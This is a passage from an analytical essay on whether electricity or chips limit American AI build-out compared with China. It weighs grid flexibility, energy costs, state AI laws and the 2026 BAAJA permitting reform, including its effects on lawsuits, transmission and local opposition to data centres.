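How far other companies can copy xAI is less certain. Latitude Media's *The great electron race* describes a site planned for Shackelford County, Texas, that would run without a grid connection, on up to 1.4 GW of gas generators. But CSIS warned that a project ordering large turbines in 2025 was unlikely to be running before 2030, because manufacturers had long backlogs. Batteries can't replace the turbines, since they run down after a few hours. They are more useful for getting a grid connection sooner, because a data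 centre with batteries can stop drawing power from the grid when demand peaks.

Researchers at Duke University have estimated how much new demand the grid could meet with that kind of flexibility. A grid needs enough plants for its few busiest hours, so it has power to spare for most of the year. The existing American grid could supply 76 GW of new data centres if they cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, with all of the cuts made at peak times. That is equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year. Ostrovsky puts US AI demand at 100 GW by 2030 if current trends continue, so 76 GW would cover most of it.

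The estimate describes what the grid could carry. Data centres would still need lines and transformers to connect to it, and a reason to be flexible. According to CSIS's *Power Access for AI*, grid planners assume that a data centre draws full power when the grid is most strained, and markets offer large customers little reward for cutting back. Ostrovsky says data centres would already be doing this if it were easy.

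The delays of 2026 partly support CSIS's argument. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of data-centre capacity American developers had planned for the year faced delay or cancellation, and attributes this to a shortage of transformers and other power equipment. The affected capacity is nearly twice the 3.3 GW that Chinese companies' AI chips draw, although not all of it was for AI. The Information reported that the grid at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, could supply only eight of a possible twenty buildings until new transmission lines were ready.

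The build-out has nevertheless continued quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is still growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If American companies could not power their chips, they would eventually stop buying so many. Instead, five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* expects a further 75% increase in 2026. Chips are scarce in America too, as Patel and Huang agreed. So power seems to be the binding constraint at many American sites, and the shortage makes the build-out slower and more expensive, but the country as a whole is short of both power and chips. "Most acutely binding" fairly described what developers faced in 2025, though it is too strong as a claim about how much AI America can run over several years.

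### What cheap power is worth

At 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, the 8.76 TWh that a 1 GW data centre uses in a year cost about $526 million, and at 3 cents about $263 million. The saving of $263 million a year is a lot of money, but it is small beside the cost of what the electricity runs. (The 3-cent difference is close to the gap between the subsidised Chinese price and the American industrial average.)

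xAI's Colossus, the Memphis data centre, had $7 billion of hardware running on 300 megawatts in March 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). That is $23 billion per gigawatt without the building. Horinger cost $6.4 billion for 170 megawatts, or $38 billion per gigawatt. Spread over five years, a plausible working life for the chips, these come to $4.7 billion and $7.5 billion a year. Halving the price of electricity therefore saves between 3% and 6% of the yearly cost of the equipment.

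The comparison looks worse for China per unit of computing. The table counts each of Colossus's 200,000 chips as one H100-equivalent, which is roughly right, and uses a lower electricity price for Horinger than for Colossus.

| | Colossus, Tennessee | Horinger, Inner Mongolia |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | About 200,000 | 81,000 |
| Power | 300 MW | 170 MW, before cooling |
| Capital cost per H100-equivalent, per year | $7,000, hardware only | $15,800 |
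| Electricity per H100-equivalent, per year | $790 at 6 cents | $550 at 3 cents |

Horinger pays half as much as Colossus for each unit of electricity, but this saves it only $240 a year per H100-equivalent because its chips use more power. Its equipment costs $8,800 a year more per H100-equivalent. Part of that difference is the building, which the Colossus figure omits. Horinger would still cost more if the Colossus figure included a realistic price for a building, or if Horinger's electricity were free.

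The same arithmetic shows why American companies worry far more about waiting for power than about its price. If $23 billion of chips sit idle for a year, the owner loses about $4.7 billion of their working life, as much as the cheaper electricity would save in 18 years. Paying 18 cents a kilowatt-hour for on-site gas would add only about $1 billion a year. Using power flexibly would cost even less, since idling the chips for 22 hours wastes about $12 million of their working life. China's main advantage in electricity is that a data centre can get it quickly, which is worth a great deal to a company that has the chips to use it.

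### When China's power would become decisive

China's electricity would determine how much AI each country runs only if China had many more chips and the United States ran badly short of power.

China will probably need until the 2030s to make the chips at home. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Nvidia should be making nearly 100 million a year by 2028. Even at Horinger's poor efficiency, 18 million would need about 38 GW, so chips would still set the limit in China. If the United States still received 72% of the compute and Nvidia's output stopped growing in 2028, America would have to leave about three-quarters of its new Nvidia chips unplugged for Huawei's 2030 output to match the rest. Counting other Chinese chipmakers would lower that fraction, and counting the chips that American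 companies design for themselves would raise it.

The argument from electricity becomes more plausible after 2030. A commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking America then, because it might have mastered the advanced lithography machines that export controls now deny it, just as American power shortages get worse. Chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, but if the compute sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the power needed for each year's new chips still rises by about 80% a year. By 2030 American AI data centres could draw nearly as much power as all of American industry does now. On-site gas and flexible demand might cover that, but they seem much less likely to cover several more years of the same growth.

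China could also get the chips sooner by buying them. If the US government let Nvidia sell freely, Chinese companies could within months fill the data centres that have power but no chips. The two countries would be competing for the same chips, and China could plug them in faster. Huang has been asking for more freedom to sell to China, which would do more to make his forecast come true than any expansion of China's grid.

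## Regulation and the case for faster permits

Huang's "50 new regulations" were state laws on AI, which govern matters such as what a developer must disclose about its models. Different laws, mostly about land, water and the grid, govern permits for power plants, power lines and data centres. People call both regulation, but a good argument against one gives little reason to oppose the other.

Advocates of a single federal AI standard and of faster permits have both cited competition with China. On 18 November 2025, two weeks after Huang's remark, Trump called on social media for one federal standard instead of fifty state ones, and warned that China would otherwise catch up easily. On 3 December Huang told reporters at the Capitol that state-by-state rules would bring the industry to a halt. On permits, Lehane had written to the White House on 27 October that America could not keep its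 lead in AI if a "regulatory chokehold" held back new power plants. A year later Trump signed a permitting law and presented it as a way to compete with China, according to One News Page's *Trump signs energy and infrastructure permitting reform bill at Interior Department* (2026).

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 contrasts China's growing grid with stagnant American capacity and recommends faster permits. It also recommends steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws.

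### Whether China regulates AI more lightly

China regulates companies that offer chatbots to the public more heavily than America does. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a provider whose service could sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the government. Its output must uphold "core socialist values". Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. The Interim Measures do exempt developers who don't offer their models to the Chinese public.

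No U.S. federal statute requires anything similar. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but they don't need the state's approval to release a model.

Huang may still have a point about the number of laws, since fifty mild regulators who disagree could be more trouble than one strict one. But a single federal law as strict as California's would resolve that inconsistency. Moonshot AI also got Kimi K3 close to the frontier under the Chinese rules, so rules of this kind probably have little effect on the race.

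Attempts to override the state laws have mostly failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. Congress had not passed an override by early December 2026.

### How a data centre gets its power

Most data centres stand on private land, so state and local authorities decide whether to allow them (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026, *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law*). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that the company usually got its state and local permits in six to nine months, while a federal wetlands permit often took 18 to 24. Many developers no longer need the wetlands permit because a court ruling narrowed the Clean Water Act,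 and dozens of data centres have skipped that step (Willson, 2026, *The 'time-consuming' permits dozens of data centers are skipping*).

Environmental review comes next if the project needs federal approval, money or land. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires the federal agency involved to study the project's environmental effects before it decides. The White House puts the average permitting review for an energy project at 4.5 years, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). Newer reviews should be shorter, because in 2023 Congress set a two-year limit on the most detailed kind, though it can be extended.

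State regulators also have to approve most power lines, and a line that crosses several states usually needs approval from each. Lehane cites Cardinal-Hickory Creek, a line between Iowa and Wisconsin that took 13 years to complete. Environmental groups fought it in court for several of those years over its route through a wildlife refuge.

Projects also have to go through interconnection, in which the grid operator studies whether a new plant or customer would overload the network and what upgrades it would require. The median power project built between 2018 and 2024 took about 4.5 years to go from connection request to operation, including construction, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures that Joule Post cites. In PJM, the grid that covers the mid-Atlantic states, the same process could take more than eight years. The data centre needs its own connection as a customer,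 which can take seven years in Northern Virginia.

The company also has to buy equipment. Lehane wrote that critical items often took more than two years to arrive, and CSIS reports that the backlog for large gas turbines runs to about 2030. Huang estimates that building the data centre takes about three years, although xAI was much faster in Memphis.

These durations can't simply be added together, because a company can order transformers while an agency is still reviewing its application. The slowest step largely sets the finishing date, so a developer whose turbine arrives in 2030 won't finish sooner by getting a permit two years early.

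### OpenAI's argument

Lehane's letter makes the case for reform on four premises:

1. China adds power faster than the United States does.
2. Power limits how much AI the United States can run.
3. Permits limit how much power the United States can build.
4. Reform would therefore speed up the building of power.

The first premise is true by a wide margin. The second is true of many American sites, though chips are scarce too. The letter is mainly about the third and fourth.

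Lehane asked the government to set a target of 100 GW of new capacity a year, which he said would close the "electron gap". That target is too low to close it, since China added about 540 GW in 2025. He also wanted faster Clean Water Act and Clean Air Act permits, deadlines for grid operators with penalties for missing them, and quicker connections for data centres that agree to use less power when the grid is strained. Much of his letter deals with supplies and workers rather than permits. He asked for tax credits for factories that make transformers, a national reserve of copper and other materials, and money to train electricians, none of which would be necessary if permits were the only obstacle.

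### What Washington has changed

| Measure | Main change | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order on data-centre permits, July 2025 | Tells agencies to speed up federal approvals for large data centres and the power plants and lines that serve them | In force |
| SPEED Act, which OpenAI endorsed | Narrows environmental reviews and shortens the deadline for lawsuits | Passed the House in December 2025 but did not become law |
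| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) | Limits lawsuits, eases the building of power lines and makes data centres pay for grid upgrades | Trump signed it on 3 December 2026 |
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) orders on large customers | Tell grid operators to fix their rules for connecting data centres | Operators filed proposals on 16 November 2026, which need FERC's approval |

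BAAJA is by far the most important of the three measures on permits. It cut the time opponents have to sue over a project's environmental review from up to six years to 150 days. A court that finds a flaw in the review can no longer cancel the approval; it can only send the review back for correction, and construction may continue in the meantime. Only people who raised the issue during the public comment period can sue, and a possible NEPA violation is no longer enough by itself for a preliminary injunction. Joule Post also reports that states must decide within nine months whether certain gas and transmission projects meet their water-quality standards.

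The effects will take time. The limits on lawsuits already apply, but the requirement that plaintiffs have commented before suing covers only projects whose comment period begins after the signing. Agencies also have 180 days to rewrite their procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026).

FERC, which regulates transmission between states, has moved more cautiously. In October 2025 the Energy Department asked it to write standard national rules for connecting large customers. In June 2026 FERC instead told the regional grid operators to fix their own rules, which was less than the administration wanted, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026). Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed (Howland,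 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

PJM planned to cut power to large customers that had not brought matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan in October because it intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The decision set back the idea that data centres could connect sooner by cutting their use at peak times, although FERC objected to PJM's version rather than to flexibility itself. PJM now proposes to study new data centres and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). If that worked, it could save many developers more time than the limits on lawsuits will.

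### Whether permits are what holds power back

The best evidence for the third premise comes from two studies of lawsuits, both of which Joule Post cites. Resources for the Future, a research institute, found that opponents sued over nearly a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects that completed a full environmental impact statement. The challenged projects took 53 months to start operating, compared with 38 for the others. The Breakthrough Institute reviewed 387 NEPA cases that federal appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022. It found that agencies won 71% of the challenges to energy projects, but that the litigation delayed those projects by 3.9 years on average.

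A 15-month delay for a third of solar projects averages five months per project. On these figures, BAAJA could save at most that much, and only if the lawsuits caused the whole delay and the law prevented all of them. Neither is likely, since people tend to sue over projects that were already difficult, and the law still allows lawsuits. Five months is also a small part of 4.5 years. The average leaves out every solar farm that never needed a full federal review.

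Reformers can reply that the threat of a lawsuit delays even projects nobody challenges, because agencies write longer reviews to protect themselves. This is plausible but hard to measure. Their case is strongest for long power lines, which cross many jurisdictions and give opponents many chances to sue. BAAJA's provisions on transmission may therefore matter more than its deadline for lawsuits. Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026) says the transmission provisions include measures to build lines between regions and to connect new power plants faster.

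Developers' plans count against the idea that regulation has a chokehold on new power. Before Congress passed the new law, they were already planning to add 86 GW in 2026, which by Lehane's way of counting is most of the way to 100 GW. Some of those projects will be delayed, but permits won't be the only reason, because transformers and other power equipment are also in short supply. Faster permits do help equipment manufacturers a little, since firmer orders make it less risky to expand a factory, but expansion takes years.

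The queue for grid connections is a separate problem. At the end of 2024 developers were waiting to connect about 2,290 GW of generation and storage, nearly twice the capacity of existing American power plants. Most of it will never get built, because developers file speculative requests to hold a place in line. Still, the queue shows that many developers want to build power plants and that the grid cannot absorb them quickly.

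Local opposition is growing, and federal reform does little to address it. Opponents blocked or delayed at least 106 data centres in the first half of 2026, with about $198 billion in planned investment, according to a Data Center Watch count reported by Liu and colleagues. The count includes delays as well as cancellations, so it overstates what opponents have stopped for good. In November, though, voters passed more than 40 local measures to pause or restrict data centres, including at least 17 total bans. *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) reports Heatmap News polling in which 71% of Americans said they would oppose a data centre near their home, up from 42% a year earlier. BAAJA leaves zoning to local governments, and some opponents expect it to make the backlash worse.

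The federal government has also obstructed power plants. Trump froze new federal approvals for wind farms on his first day back in office. In August 2025 his administration halted work on Revolution Wind, an offshore project near Rhode Island that was about 80% complete, until a judge let it resume. The Interior Department has put solar and wind projects through extra layers of political review since July 2025. Most of what American developers add is solar panels and batteries, so these measures slow the sources they can build fastest. The administration Lehane was writing to created this permitting problem, which is different from the one he described.

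BAAJA partly addresses this. It limits the government's power to withdraw approval from a project that already has its final permit, according to ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026). That protects a half-built wind farm better than one still waiting for a permit. Trump's agencies will carry out the law. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat who helped write it, wanted it to produce more renewable energy, which Trump has not been keen to support, according to Portuondo's *Trump signs permitting bill into law* (2026).

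Permits limit US electricity supply, especially transmission, but they are one obstacle among several and often not the slowest. Permitting reform should add a good deal of capacity over a decade but very little before 2030. The added capacity could still be useful, because a power shortage could matter most to the AI race in the 2030s.

### Objections to the law

Environmental groups object that BAAJA weakens the review of projects that could do lasting damage. A coalition of 185 organisations called the bill a "back-door deal" for AI data centres and the fossil-fuel plants that power them, according to Center for Biological Diversity's *185 Groups Slam Permitting Bill's Sweetheart Deal for Data Centers* (2026). Gas is a real concern. If developers completed every gas plant planned for data-centre sites, American emissions from electricity would rise by about 10% from their 2025 level, according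 to a BloombergNEF estimate that Liu and colleagues cite.

Supporters answer that the law keeps the main protections and that clean energy needs it too. St. John's *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill* (2026) reports that even groups that fought the bill consider its transmission reforms vital to American climate goals. R Street Institute's *BAAJA Blast Part 2* (2026) defends the law's exemptions from detailed review for putting new wires on existing power lines and upgrading existing gas pipelines. These exemptions are easy to defend because the projects use existing routes.

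The rule that construction may continue while an agency corrects its review is harder to defend. Agencies won 71% of the energy cases in the Breakthrough Institute's sample, which suggests that most lawsuits delayed projects for nothing, but they lost more than a quarter. In cases like those, a developer could now finish a pipeline before the agency has properly studied its effect on a river, and by then the study is of little use. A short deadline for lawsuits would have removed much of the delay without this risk.

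The other main objection is that data centres raise household electricity bills. BAAJA requires them to pay for their own grid connections and upgrades. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that developers must also supply their own power and make sure that local prices don't rise, ABC News reported. Paying for connections and upgrades is much the easier promise to keep, because a grid operator can work out who needed a new substation and bill them. If a data centre bids up the price of electricity across a whole region, every household there pays more, and nobody can directly measure how much of the increase the data centre caused. Liu and colleagues say the details of the requirement remain unclear.

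### The case without China

The case for reform would hold even if China had no AI companies, because slow permits and long queues make electricity more expensive and keep old plants running. Lavelle and Gearino (2026) report in *Long-Awaited Senate Deal to Speed Permitting Faces Familiar Hurdles* that clean-energy advocates called the reforms crucial to moving away from fossil fuels.

Even Lehane's 100 GW makes more sense as an estimate of American needs. With the mix of plants that developers built in 2025, 100 GW of new capacity would generate about 177 TWh a year, enough for 20 data centres of 1 GW each. Five years of building at that rate would supply roughly the 100 GW that Ostrovsky expects American AI to need by 2030, if nobody else used the new electricity and no old plants closed.

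The comparison with China shows that a large country can add power very quickly, but not that permits explain why China does it faster than the United States. State-owned companies build and run China's grid, and Chinese factories make most of the solar panels and batteries that go into it. An American law on environmental lawsuits would not change either of these facts.

The AI race may not have helped BAAJA politically either. Within hours of the bill's release, its opponents were planning to tie it to data centres, according to a leaked transcript that Heatmap News cites. Whitehouse promoted it as a measure against AI companies, calling it a "bipartisan whack against an industry run amok". House Democrats still voted 165 to 46 against it, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Permitting 'reform' bill likely to accelerate construction of pipelines* (2026), and it passed because Republicans backed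 it 203 to 11.
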